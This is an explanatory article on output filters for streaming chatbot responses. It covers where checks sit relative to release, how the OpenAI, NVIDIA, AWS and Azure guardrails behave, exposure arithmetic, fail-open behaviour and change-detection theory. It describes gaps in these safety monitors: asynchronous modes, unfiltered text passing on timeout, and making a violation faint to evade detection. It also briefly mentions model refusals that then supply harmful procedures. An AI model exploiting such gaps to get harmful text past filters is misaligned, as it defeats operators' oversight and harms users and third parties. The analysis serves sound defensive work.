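# Output filters that judge a response after it has been shown: how they are bypassed and what they can still do

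## How a response reaches the reader, and where a filter can check it

Products built on large language models usually have more than one safety measure. The operator trains the model to decline harmful requests and often adds an output filter, which is a separate program, usually a classifier, that judges the model's response against a content policy. Social networks run similar software on posts, but a post is finished before it is checked, while a chatbot's answer typically appears on the user's screen as the model generates it. The user may therefore already have some or all of the text when the filter reaches its verdict.

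So an output filter can fail by recognising a violation after the reader has seen it, or by checking the violating text and passing it. Holding text back until the check is done prevents only the first failure.

### Tokens and streaming

A language model produces text in tokens, short units that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The server processes the user's prompt in one go and then generates the response one token at a time, each token depending on all those before it. Gaikwad (2026), in the Internet-Draft *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, calls these two phases prefill and decode. The draft is one researcher's work in progress, not a standard. The end of an answer doesn't exist yet when the model produces the beginning, so no filter, however fast, can inspect it early.

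An operator can wait until the model has finished a response and send it all at once. OpenAI's API does this by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, but it can also stream the response, sending it piece by piece while the model is still generating the rest.

Products stream because people dislike waiting at an empty screen. The usual measure of that wait is time to first token, which Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, defines as the time between sending a request and receiving the first token of output. NVIDIA's *Metrics* documentation page gives the total wait as time to first token plus generation time. Without streaming, the user sees nothing until that total has elapsed. *DiSCo* (2025), a paper on text streaming, puts time to first token anywhere from hundreds of milliseconds to over ten seconds. Artificial Analysis, which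 benchmarks commercial models, lists 2.46 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low setting. If an answer then takes 7.5 seconds to generate, streaming lets the user start reading after about two and a half seconds instead of about ten.

Once a response starts to appear, its text arrives much faster than people can read it. *DiSCo* gives a reading speed of 4 to 5 tokens a second for adults aged 25 to 44. Artificial Analysis measures GPT-6 Astra at 54 tokens a second at its maximum setting, and two 2026 news items, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, give 52.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 78.1 for DeepSeek's flagship. All three models produce text at least ten times as fast as those adults read.

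### From the model to the screen

Gaikwad's draft on benchmarking profiles describes a typical arrangement in which a request enters through a gateway that handles login and routing. A filter then inspects the prompt before it reaches the engine that runs the model. The response passes through a filter that inspects the output, then back through the gateway.

From there it crosses the network. OpenAI's guide describes streaming over server-sent events, a web technique for sending a series of small messages over one open connection. Gaikwad's terminology draft notes that network buffering and proxies can bunch several tokens into one packet, so that a burst of text follows a short gap. In the user's browser, a script adds each piece to the page, and the browser draws it.

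The most important step here is release, when text leaves the operator's control on its way to the user's device. Release comes slightly before display. If text is stuck in a proxy beyond the operator's servers, nobody has seen it yet, but the operator can no longer stop it. The operator can only send the page an instruction to delete the text, and this fails unless the receiving software carries it out. A developer who calls the model from their own program may have no such page.

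### What an output filter decides

Most filters of this type produce a score, not a yes or no. HaloGuard 2.0, an openly available filter that Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe, estimates at every token the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It takes the user's prompt into account, since "Sure, here is the recipe" may be harmless or not depending on what the user asked for. To turn scores into decisions the operator sets a threshold, the score at which the system treats the text as a violation. (Some systems, HaloGuard among them, apply more elaborate rules than a single cut-off.)

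A filter will make errors at any threshold. A false alarm is a harmless response that the filter stops, and a miss is a violating response that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Judgment to Interference* that the provider should choose the balance according to the setting. This seems right, because the harm from each kind of error is different for a children's homework helper than for a security engineer's tool. False alarms are easy to underrate because each one is minor, but at a million harmless answers a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means ten thousand interrupted answers. These interruptions affect some users more than others. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of a nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a historian asking about chemical attacks in the First World War. Answers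 to such people share most of their vocabulary with the answers that the filter is meant to stop.

An input filter, by contrast, judges the user's request before the model starts responding. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that this is easier in one respect, because an input filter receives a complete request, while an output filter on a streaming product must often judge a fragment. But an input filter cannot check what the model then produces. Some operators run both, and OpenAI can return separate moderation results for the input and output of the same call.

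Unlike a filter's block, the model's own refusal is a behaviour that the developer trained into the model, so it appears as ordinary generated text. It can also be partial. Lenin and colleagues describe responses that first decline and then supply the procedure anyway. They label these unsafe because the label depends on the content, even when the response opens with a polite refusal. Li and colleagues argue for an external check because refusal training is unreliable and, when it fails, nothing else keeps the harmful text from the user. From the outside, a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look identical. In the profiles draft, Gaikwad therefore asks testers to identify the source of each refusal where they can, since a count of all refusals is a poor measure of how well the filter works.

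### A running example

For example, a user might ask how toxic a certain pesticide is and get a 600-token answer, streamed at 80 tokens a second. The answer starts as a sound explanation, but at token 120 it turns into instructions for making the pesticide. Lenin and colleagues mention this kind of drift as something a prompt filter cannot catch, because nothing is wrong with the question.

The response first breaks the policy at token 120, which is called the onset. Gaikwad's terminology draft equates 20 tokens a second with about 900 English words a minute, so the whole answer is roughly 450 words long and the onset comes about 90 words in. The user receives the onset 1.5 seconds after the first token arrives, and the last token 7.5 seconds after it. This speed is close to the DeepSeek figure above and faster than the other two. At 54 tokens a second, the answer would take about 11 seconds.

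The example is simplified in that it counts all 481 tokens from the onset to the end as violating. Real harmful answers also contain harmless sentences. In a dataset of labelled responses built by Li and colleagues, 46 percent of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts were harmful.

An onset at token 120 is also later than in many real violations, which would start at token 1. Only 2.2 percent of the 144,721 unsafe responses in HaloGuard 2.0's main training set contained any safe text before the harm began. Kavumba and colleagues tested their filter on 813 unsafe responses in which the location of the harm was marked, and in 91 percent of them the marked sentence was the first. Those collections lean towards models that comply with a harmful request straight away, so they probably understate how often a legitimate conversation drifts into harm. Still, an onset at token 120 is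 fairly favourable to the operator, because a second and a half of harmless text comes first.

### Three positions for the check

An operator can place the check at three points relative to release.

With a **check before release**, the server holds text until the filter has passed it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for guardrails on streamed responses in Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, which also offers an asynchronous mode. With a **check alongside release**, the server sends text immediately while the filter runs in parallel and can stop the rest. With a **check after completion**, the filter judges the whole response after it has been generated and sent.

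| Position | Where the text is when the verdict comes | What the operator can still do | Violating tokens already sent in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | On the server | Withhold it | None of the text it stops |
| Alongside release | Partly on the user's device | Cut off the rest; ask the page to delete what it has shown | Token 120 up to wherever the stop takes effect |
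| After completion | Entirely on the user's device | Ask the page to delete it, or only record the violation | All 481 |

HaloGuard 2.0 supplies a verdict, and the application around it determines whether to stop the stream, replace the rest of the response with something safe, or let the response finish and send it for review. The position of the check limits the available actions, because the application can't withhold text that has already been shown.

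The position of the check is separate from how much text the filter judges at a time. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering sentence by sentence, distinguishes checks after every token, after every sentence and after the whole response, and observes that a check on the whole response cannot intervene before generation finishes. Whether the user has seen the text by then depends on how the operator delivers it. An operator who holds back the entire answer until the filter has judged it is checking before release, and can stop a violation from reaching anyone. An operator who streams the answer and then runs the same filter on it is checking after completion. The filter is just as likely to recognise the violation, but the user has already received it.

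Holding text back delays the reader, and the delay depends on how much text is held. If the operator holds the whole response in the running example, the user waits for the time to first token, the full 7.5 seconds of generation and the check itself, which defeats the purpose of streaming. Kavumba and colleagues write that an operator whose filter is built for complete text must accept either this delay or an "exposure window" in which unsafe text may already be on display. As a compromise, the operator can hold back one chunk at a time (a block of consecutive tokens that the filter judges together) and release each chunk once it passes. The user then waits only for the first chunk before starting to read, but the filter has to judge each chunk without the text that follows it.

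Because the filter can't see the rest of the response, it makes errors that a filter on finished text never makes. Lenin and colleagues name two. The filter may stop a response that looked suspicious at first but would have stayed harmless, or it may stop a harmful response only after the user has seen the harm. An ordinary count of misses leaves out the second error because the filter did recognise the violation, and a test that checks only the label would score it as a success.

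Lenin and colleagues consider a check after completion suitable for auditing responses in batches, and an operator can use a record of violations to see which requests get past the other defences. But such a check doesn't stop the text from reaching the user. OpenAI warns in its guide that moderation scores requested with a streamed response arrive only after the full output is available, not with the partial text.

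### Whom the filter protects

How much a late verdict matters depends on who stands to be hurt, and content policies cover at least three sorts of people.

One is the reader, when reading the text is itself the harm, as when someone in distress receives a graphic passage about self-harm. A brief display may do less damage here than one would expect from the raw numbers, because people read much more slowly than models stream. *TokenFlow* (2025), a paper on streaming services, models a reader who starts at the first token and continues at a steady pace. At 4 to 5 tokens a second, this person has read fewer than 40 tokens of the running example when the last one arrives, and won't reach token 120 for another 16 to 22 seconds. Even a check after completion could catch the passage before it was read, if the page deleted the text promptly. Real readers skim, though, and a disturbing phrase can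 catch the eye from halfway down the screen. The extra time also depends on fast delivery. *Streaming, Fast and Slow* (2025) proposes matching the streaming rate to the reader's pace to save computing resources, and under such a scheme the user would read the harmful passage more or less as it arrived.

The situation is different when the reader wants the content and its use would harm other people, as with the synthesis instructions in the running example. This reader has no reason to cooperate and can record the screen or have a program save each piece as it arrives, so reading speed and how long the text stays visible don't matter. Deleting the text from the page does nothing once the reader has a copy, but cutting off the stream still helps to the extent that the missing part was needed. A stop at token 200 may be nearly as good as a refusal if the crucial step comes at token 500, but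 it is useless if that step comes at token 130.

The filter may also be protecting someone outside the conversation whose private data appears in the answer. Gaikwad's profiles draft lists leaks of personal information among the threats that an output check should address. Such data is often so short that a filter running alongside release will seldom be quick enough to cut it off midway. At the speed of the running example, a ten-token phone number appears in an eighth of a second, and stopping the remaining text afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure. Prompt deletion does some good if the reader had asked about something else and may never notice the number, but a reader who was trying to obtain it needs only a glance. The number's owner will probably never learn that it appeared, and has an interest in every copy of the answer, including those the operator keeps.

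## What commercial guardrails do while a response streams

A developer building on a commercial model can often add a vendor's output filter instead of writing one. Vendors call such a filter, or a package of them, a guardrail. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft document how their guardrails handle a response, and all four check it before release by default.

When a developer turns on streaming, AWS and Microsoft still check each chunk of text before releasing it, unless the developer selects a second, faster mode. OpenAI's and NVIDIA's packages default to the safe option of not streaming. If the developer turns streaming on, these packages release text while the check is still running, although NVIDIA's has a further setting that prevents this. A developer who only wanted text to appear sooner may therefore weaken the filter without meaning to.

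### OpenAI Guardrails

OpenAI Guardrails is a library that wraps a developer's calls to a model. By default, every check finishes before the application shows any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. OpenAI recommends this mode where compliance is critical.

Developers turn on streaming with one parameter. The library still checks the user's input first, since those checks don't depend on the answer. The model's text then goes straight to the user while the output checks run in parallel. OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger" and recommends this mode for low-risk applications where speed matters.

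The guide does not define "briefly" in tokens, characters or seconds, and the exposure is brief only if the page or app deletes the text afterwards. The guide also offers no mode between the two, such as holding each chunk until it passes. A developer who wants that has to build it or use another product.

### NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit, also available as a ready-made service, that runs checks called rails on what goes into and comes out of a model. By default it generates and validates the whole response before returning any of it, as NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* explains. With streaming enabled, the checks become incremental:

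1. The service collects the model's tokens in a buffer.
2. When the buffer reaches the chunk size, which is 200 tokens in NVIDIA's configuration, the output rails check it.
3. The service keeps the last 50 tokens as context for the next check, so that a violation straddling the boundary doesn't get split in two.

If those 50 tokens count towards the next 200, as the description suggests, the second check comes at token 350 and covers tokens 151 to 350. Every later check then comes after another 150 tokens.

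A chunk of 200 tokens is about 150 words, or 2.5 seconds of text in the running example. NVIDIA recommends 200 to 256 tokens for rails that need context, such as those that check for invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make the rails more likely to miss a violation spread over several chunks.

A separate setting, stream-first, determines what the user receives before a check. When it is on, the service sends each token to the user immediately and puts a copy in the buffer. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* lists this as the default. If the violation starts at token 120, the user has received 81 violating tokens by token 200, the earliest point at which the first check can start. An answer shorter than 200 tokens never fills the buffer, so any check begins only after the user has the whole answer. With the setting off, each chunk would presumably wait for its check,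 and the user would wait at least 2.5 seconds longer for the first word.

When a rail detects a violation, the service puts an error message into the stream. NVIDIA acknowledges that the user may already have seen the objectionable text by then, and leaves it to the calling application to handle this. Two of the sample programs in NVIDIA's guide print each piece of text as it arrives, with only a comment telling the developer to add a check for the error message. If a developer copies one of these samples and overlooks the comment, the application will not act on violations the filter detects, and the only text kept from the user will be whatever the service itself withholds.

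*Stream Smarter and Safer* is inconsistent about whether streaming can expose unsafe content. It claims that checking chunk by chunk "ensures partial outputs don't expose unsafe content", which is true only if each chunk is held until it has been checked. But the configuration in the same post turns on stream-first, which shows chunks before they are checked, and the post concedes in its conclusion that streaming risks exposing unsafe content before validation is complete.

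NVIDIA also measured how much time streaming saves. It timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without streaming and recorded the time to first token:

| | Streaming on | Streaming off |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 3.68 |
| Median | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| Shortest | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Longest | 0.93 | 7.42 |

NVIDIA gives no unit, but the figures are almost certainly in seconds. It calls its timing script "very basic", and 20 requests is a small sample, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be noise. More seriously, the test ran with stream-first on, so the 0.55 seconds include no wait for an output check, and the test doesn't measure how fast the rails work or how much violating text would reach users.

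The comparison also omits streaming with each chunk held until it passes, the configuration a cautious developer would most want to know about. It might save very little time. The two means are 3.1 seconds apart, enough for about 250 tokens at 80 tokens a second. If GPT-4o ran at that speed (NVIDIA doesn't give its speed or the length of the answers), a typical answer in the test was barely longer than one chunk, so waiting for the first chunk would have taken nearly as long as waiting for the whole answer.

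### Amazon Bedrock

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Bedrock checks the user's input and then the model's response. If the response violates a policy, Bedrock either replaces it with a message the customer wrote in advance or masks the sensitive parts. For instance, it can hide a phone number and let the rest of the answer through.

By default, Bedrock filters a streamed response synchronously, holding one or more chunks until it has scanned them. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk as soon as it is available and scans in the background. If the scan finds a violation, Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow. AWS warns that chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes, and sets no limit on how many can go out before then.

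The asynchronous mode doesn't support masking of sensitive information, because a service can't edit text it has already sent. Blocking later chunks is a poor substitute when the data is as short as a phone number. A company that relies on masking to keep customers' details out of its support assistant's answers should therefore use the synchronous mode. Developers can still use the asynchronous mode for other features, because the mode is a field in the guardrail configuration that goes with a streaming request, as in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*.

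The delay added by the synchronous mode depends on how often Bedrock runs the filter. For Bedrock's agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* gives the same figure for streaming generally. If an English word takes six characters including the space, and a token is three-quarters of a word, then 50 characters are about 8 words or 11 tokens. The model in the running example produces that much in 0.14 seconds, so holding it adds little delay beyond the scan itself, and far less than holding a 200-token chunk in NeMo would. But unless the scan also covers earlier text, the filter has only about eight words by which to judge the response.

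Frequent checks are expensive, though. AWS charges for guardrails in text units of 1,000 characters and counts a shorter piece as a full unit, so a check on 50 characters costs as much as a check on 1,000. The *Best practices* post gives the example of a team of 15 developers whose coding assistant writes functions of about 5,000 characters. Each function triggers 100 checks, and when all 15 developers work at once the system hits its usage limits. The post puts the load at 1,500 checks a second, but that would require the assistant to write each function in one second, which current models can't do. At 80 tokens a second, a function takes about 14 seconds, so the 15 developers together cause roughly 110 checks a second.

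AWS's post recommends raising the interval to 1,000 characters for interactive sessions in which the developer wants to halt generation as soon as a violation appears. This cuts the checks per function from 100 to 5, but it makes it harder to halt generation promptly. In synchronous mode, the wait for the first text grows from 0.14 seconds to nearly three seconds. In asynchronous mode, up to 1,000 characters are sent before the scan that covers them starts.

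The post's other suggestion is to check at a few fixed points instead of scanning continuously, such as when the code is complete and when the assistant is about to save it to a file. This suits code because insecure code usually does its damage when somebody runs it, so a check after the code is shown but before it is used can still prevent the damage. It wouldn't help with a passage that does harm when someone reads it.

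Some customers reach Bedrock through a gateway, software between their application and the model service, and the gateway can apply its own rule. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that by default withholds the entire stream until the finished response passes a single scan. The user then gets the whole answer at once, even though both the application and the model are streaming. LiteLLM also offers an audit mode that streams the text while the scan runs.

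### Azure OpenAI

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also buffers streamed responses by default. It collects some text, runs the filter on it, and either releases the text or returns an error in its place, repeating this until the response ends. The user therefore receives chunks rather than single tokens, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. If the third chunk violates the policy, the user has already received the first two, but both had passed the filter.

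Developers notice the buffering. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular programming toolkit AI SDK, describes Azure's streaming as slow and in big chunks. One user-reported fix it lists is switching the output filter from its default to "Asynchronous Filter". This also makes the filter check text while it is being released instead of beforehand.

With the asynchronous filter, Azure sends each token immediately and reports the filter's findings later, in separate messages called annotations, when the user already has the text. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of where it occurs. Of the four vendors, only Microsoft gives such a figure.

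By the same conversion as before, 1,000 characters are about 170 words or 220 tokens. The model in the running example produces them in 2.8 seconds, and a typical reader needs most of a minute to read them. In that example, the stop could come as late as about token 340.

Microsoft doesn't specify whether the guarantee's window starts at the first or last violating character, which makes a large difference when the violation is several paragraphs long. The guarantee also covers only timing, so if the filter doesn't recognise a violation, it sends no signal.

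Two sample streams in Microsoft's documentation show the delay. In one, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". After the words stream out, an annotation covering characters 65 to 1,056 reports no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. The next message covers the same range, reports protected text (a match with known copyrighted material) and ends the stream. Since annotations refer only to text already sent, the user had by then received about 990 characters, close to the full window.

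In the other sample, the user asks what colour is and gets a harmless answer. The last annotation, which covers text up to character 571, arrives after the end-of-answer marker. So with a short answer, Azure's parallel filter can finish after the model does, as NeMo's can. An application that stops reading the stream at the marker would miss that last annotation.

Microsoft has become less restrictive about who may use the asynchronous filter. When Zarfati (2023) introduced it in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, customers had to apply, and Microsoft reserved it for approved, trusted customers with suitable uses. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as open to all customers, although whoever configures it needs permission to change filtering policies. The warning about harmful text reaching the user is almost word for word the same. The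 newer guide recommends the filter only for applications that can remove text from the user's screen, and gives internal development tools and creative writing assistants as examples. It recommends the buffered default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

### Copyright cover and billing

Azure customers who choose the asynchronous filter can also lose legal protection. Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims over what the models produce. To be covered, customers must instruct the model to avoid infringement and test the product for reproduced third-party material, according to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. For open-ended text generation, they must also keep the protected-text filter on.

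Under a further condition in force since May 2024, the commitment doesn't cover text that the asynchronous filter retroactively flags as protected. It covers code flagged this way only if the customer complies with the licence the filter cites. The streaming guides are less definite, warning that such content "may not" or "might not" be eligible. The conditions page is safer to rely on because it defines what customers must do to keep their cover.

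As worded on that page, the exclusion applies to text that the filter flags late but not to text that it never flags. So a customer who meets the other conditions could keep the cover if the filter never flags a song, but lose it if the filter flags the song 900 characters in. In the "Hey Jude" sample, the filter works as designed and the customer bears the copyright risk for the text already sent.

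Billing gives customers little reason to prefer either Azure mode. When the filter stops a response, Microsoft charges in both modes for the prompt and the tokens generated before the stop. AWS similarly says that a customer whose guardrail blocks a response pays for the model's work up to that point and for the guardrail's evaluation of both prompt and response. If the guardrail blocks the input, AWS charges only for the evaluation.

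### When the filter fails to answer

Sometimes a filter returns no verdict because it has crashed or timed out. The system can then let the text through unchecked (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

According to Microsoft, Azure completes a request without filtering if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time. The response still carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error entry in the filter results. Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry. An application that doesn't check will treat unfiltered text as text that passed the filter. Microsoft's example is a non-streaming request, but the stated rule makes no exception for streaming.

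Azure's buffered mode vets all text only while the filter is running and keeping up, which weakens the assurance it provides. But failing open keeps a customer's product working through an outage, which may be the right choice for a tool that summarises meeting notes. A developer who would rather withhold unchecked text can treat the error entry as a block, if the application hasn't displayed the text yet.

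The evidence on what Bedrock does when a scan crashes is indirect. In AWS's scenario, 15 developers overload the system, get throttling errors, and see their code completions stall midway. That resembles failing closed, but the scenario illustrates a customer exceeding a usage limit, not a crashed scan.

Customers who call Bedrock's filter as a separate step can choose whether it fails closed or open. For example, a gateway from MuleSoft, a company that sells software for connecting business systems, rejects a request by default if Bedrock doesn't return a result within five seconds. The customer can set it to let the traffic through unmoderated instead.

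Neither OpenAI's guide to its two modes nor NVIDIA's two guides explain what happens when the filter fails. A developer who uses either package can find out by making the filter unreachable in a test system and checking what the user receives.

The effect of a slow filter also depends on the mode. In a buffered mode, it delays the reader. When the filter runs alongside release, text keeps reaching the reader while the system waits for a result. With a five-second limit and a rate of 80 tokens a second, 400 tokens get through before the system registers a problem. Failing closed at that point blocks only the remaining text, and usually cuts off a harmless answer.

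| Product | Default mode | Faster mode | Stated exposure in the faster mode | If the filter errors or times out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails | No streaming; all checks finish before any output appears | Text streams at once; output checks run in parallel | Violating text may briefly appear; no limit given | OpenAI's guide gives no rule |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | No streaming; the rails check the whole response first | Stream-first; the rails check 200-token chunks with 50 tokens of context | Objectionable text may already have reached the user; no limit given | NVIDIA's guides give no rule |
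| Amazon Bedrock | Streams each chunk after scanning it | Asynchronous; no masking of sensitive information | Chunks may contain inappropriate content until the scan completes; no limit given | No explicit rule; errors and stalled answers in AWS's overload scenario |
| Azure OpenAI | Streams each chunk after filtering it | Asynchronous filter | Signal within about 1,000 characters (roughly 220 tokens) of the violating content | Text passes unfiltered, with an error entry in the results |

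## How much has been shown when the filter fires

Microsoft's 1,000-character window applies to one product. For a filter without a published limit, an operator can estimate how much violating text the user sees by working out where the stream stops.

Exposure is the amount of violating content released before the filter's stop takes effect. The tokens of a response are numbered from 1 to N, with the onset at token A and the last released token at S. Exposure is measured as the number of violating tokens from A to S, inclusive. In the running example, every token from the onset onwards counts as violating, so the exposure is S − A + 1. If the filter fires only after the whole answer has been released, or never fires, S equals N.

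### Three causes of exposure

In the running example, the violation starts at token 120 and text streams at 80 tokens a second. Suppose the filter runs alongside release, needs 15 tokens beyond the onset to recognise the violation, runs every 50 tokens, and takes 250 milliseconds to return a verdict. Three delays then add up:

1. **Detection delay.** The first words of a violation rarely give it away. A sentence that opens with "To prepare this, you will need" could be leading up to a soup recipe. The filter would have enough evidence at token 135.
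2. **Waiting for the next check.** The filter ran at token 100, before anything was wrong, and doesn't run again until token 150.
3. **Verdict time.** The server keeps sending text while the filter works. In 250 milliseconds it sends 20 more tokens, so the stream stops at token 170.

When the filter fires, the user has already received tokens 120 to 170, which is 51 violating tokens, or about 38 words. If the filter had checked only after the response was complete, the user would have received all 481 violating tokens, or about 360 words.

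As long as the answer doesn't end first, the general formula is:

exposure = 1 + detection delay + wait for the next check + (tokens per second × verdict time)

The 1 is the onset token itself. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters:

| Set-up | Detection delay | Wait | Verdict time in tokens | Stream stops at | Violating tokens out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 15 | 15 | 20 | 170 | 51 |
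| Check at every token | 15 | 0 | 20 | 155 | 36 |
| Check every 200 tokens | 15 | 65 | 20 | 220 | 101 |
| Verdict takes one second | 15 | 15 | 80 | 230 | 111 |
| Onset at token 136 instead of 120 | 15 | 49 | 20 | 220 | 85 |
| Check after completion | – | – | – | 600 | 481 |

The exposure in the running example is slightly below average. If violations start at random points in the schedule and checks are 50 tokens apart, the average wait for the next check is 24.5 tokens, which makes the average exposure about 60 tokens.

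The checking schedule can also cancel out the benefit of a faster filter. In the running example, a filter that recognised the violation instantly would still expose 51 tokens, because it could not act before the check at token 150. A filter that needed 30 tokens to recognise the violation would expose the same number, but one that needed 31 would miss that check and expose 101. An operator who wants to reduce exposure should therefore find out which delay contributes most to it before paying for a classifier that recognises violations sooner.

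If an operator switches to a faster model and leaves the filter unchanged, users see more tokens before the filter reaches a verdict. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5 at about 91 tokens a second. At that speed, about 23 tokens appear during a 250-millisecond verdict, compared with 20 at 80 tokens a second.

More hardware can shorten the wait and the verdict time, but it can't supply evidence that the model hasn't written yet. A test case in *ADTGuard* (2026) isolates this problem because the filter scores every token and withholds the one that triggers it, so neither the wait nor the verdict time adds exposure. The filter fired at token 105 of a 236-token list of suggestions containing euphemistic ridicule. It withheld six suggestions, but four had already been shown, so the paper calls the result a curtailed continuation, not zero exposure. The paper doesn't mark where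 the harm began, so the exact exposure is unknown.

Some of the detection delay comes from the rule for stopping a response based on its scores. Kavumba and colleagues count a response as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. This prevents a single stray score from interrupting a harmless answer, but it delays detection by at least one token. The multilingual rule in HaloGuard 2.0 needs three tokens, and Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't flag a harmful answer that is only one or two tokens long.

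Detection delay is also hard to measure. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) says that most violations in existing test sets start too early to show whether a filter stays silent through a harmless opening and then reacts when the response turns harmful. It introduces a test set that puts safe openings before both safe and unsafe continuations. Labels can also be too coarse to measure the delay precisely. The test set that Kavumba and colleagues used marks the harmful sentence but not the harmful token, so they count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of that sentence, even if the whole sentence has been shown.

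### What a reader has read by then

Exposure counts the text that has left the server, which is usually far more than a person has read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At three-quarters of a word per token, 238 words a minute is 5.3 tokens a second, slightly more than the 4 to 5 that *DiSCo* gives.

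The stream in the example stops 2.1 seconds after the first token arrives, when an average reader who starts at the top has read about eight words. That reader would need almost 23 seconds to reach the violation, and someone reading 300 words a minute would need 18. Brysbaert also cites an older estimate of 650 words a minute for people scanning a text for a particular word, who would need more than eight seconds. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension at 800 words a minute, in a laboratory that flashed words one at a time in the same spot. At that speed, reaching the violation would take nearly seven seconds.

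So if the page withdraws the text as soon as the stream stops, even the fastest of these readers won't have reached the violation. Children, older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly, which leaves more time to withdraw the text in a product such as a homework helper. The margin disappears if the page scrolls to keep the newest line in view, because the reader may then be looking at the words the filter is about to flag.

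A program that records the stream has all 170 tokens when the stream stops, including the 51 violating ones. The exposure is therefore the exact number of tokens in a recording, but only an upper limit on how many a person has taken in.

### Why the filter can't simply fire sooner

An operator could shorten the detection delay by lowering the filter's threshold, but the filter would then stop more harmless answers. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) describes the general problem, in which someone watches a series of observations whose statistical pattern changes at an unknown moment and wants to raise the alarm as soon as possible after the change, while rarely raising it before. For an output filter, the observations are tokens and the change is the onset of harmful content.

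The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CuSum. For each new token, the filter works out how much more probable that token is in violating text than in harmless text, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The result is positive if the token points to a violation and negative if it points the other way. The filter adds it to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and fires when the total reaches a threshold:

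new total = max(0, old total + log(probability if violating ÷ probability if harmless))

The total keeps falling back to zero in harmless text and climbs once the violation starts. The average climb per token measures how much evidence each violating token adds. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between violating and harmless text, in nats if the logarithm is natural.

The classical result, which goes back to work by Gary Lorden in 1971, connects delay to false alarms:

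delay ≈ ln(mean time to a false alarm) ÷ information gained per token

The mean time to a false alarm is the average number of harmless tokens that the filter lets through before it fires by mistake. As false alarms become very rare, CuSum's worst-case average delay is, to a first approximation, the shortest that any method can achieve. To make false alarms rare, the operator has to set the threshold at about the logarithm of the desired mean time to a false alarm, and the filter has to accumulate that much evidence before it fires.

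For example, an operator might accept interrupting 1 percent of harmless 600-token answers, which is one false alarm in about 60,000 tokens. The natural logarithm of 60,000 is 11, so if each violating token supplies 0.73 nats of evidence, the delay is 11 ÷ 0.73, or 15 tokens, as in the running example. A typical violating token then roughly doubles the likelihood of a violation relative to harmless text, and about fifteen doublings are enough to reach the threshold that keeps false alarms this rare.

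Because of the logarithm, making false alarms rarer adds little delay. Interrupting only 0.1 percent of harmless answers would raise the delay from 15 tokens to 18. Weak evidence adds much more, since halving the information per token doubles the delay. If a violation read so much like ordinary text that each token supplied 0.1 nats, the filter would need about 110 tokens. Veeravalli and Banerjee illustrate a faint change with a series of random numbers whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, and their algorithm takes around 500 further observations to detect it. Someone trying to get past a filter would want to make the change faint, and *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies an opponent who tries to keep it hidden.

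### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is a useful guide to what affects a filter's delay, but it predicts a real filter's delay poorly. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared the theory with trained detectors. These detectors looked for hallucinations, passages in which a model makes things up, so the paper's numbers don't transfer directly to harmful content. Harmful instructions may well be easier to spot, because fabricated claims tend to look like true ones.

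He used 2,700 model responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination, and set the mean time to a false alarm at 100 tokens. He estimated that 3.5 nats of information per token were available to his detectors, so the formula gives a minimum delay of ln(100) ÷ 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. His quickest detector, a neural network with a running memory, had an average delay of 11.5 tokens. A simpler one that applied a linear formula to each token averaged 30.8.

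One reason for the gap is that the theory assumes the filter has the exact probability of each token in both kinds of text, while a trained classifier has only a learned score that approximates this. The score in Itkin's network captured 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. Rescaling the score can't change that figure, and the network did no better when he gave it additional informative features.

The basic theory also assumes that observations are independent, but a filter's scores at neighbouring tokens are nearly the same because they rest on nearly the same text. The correlation in Itkin's data was 0.94. The uncorrected formula predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens for his network, half of what he observed. With the standard correction for correlated data, it predicted about 126 tokens, ten times the observed delay.

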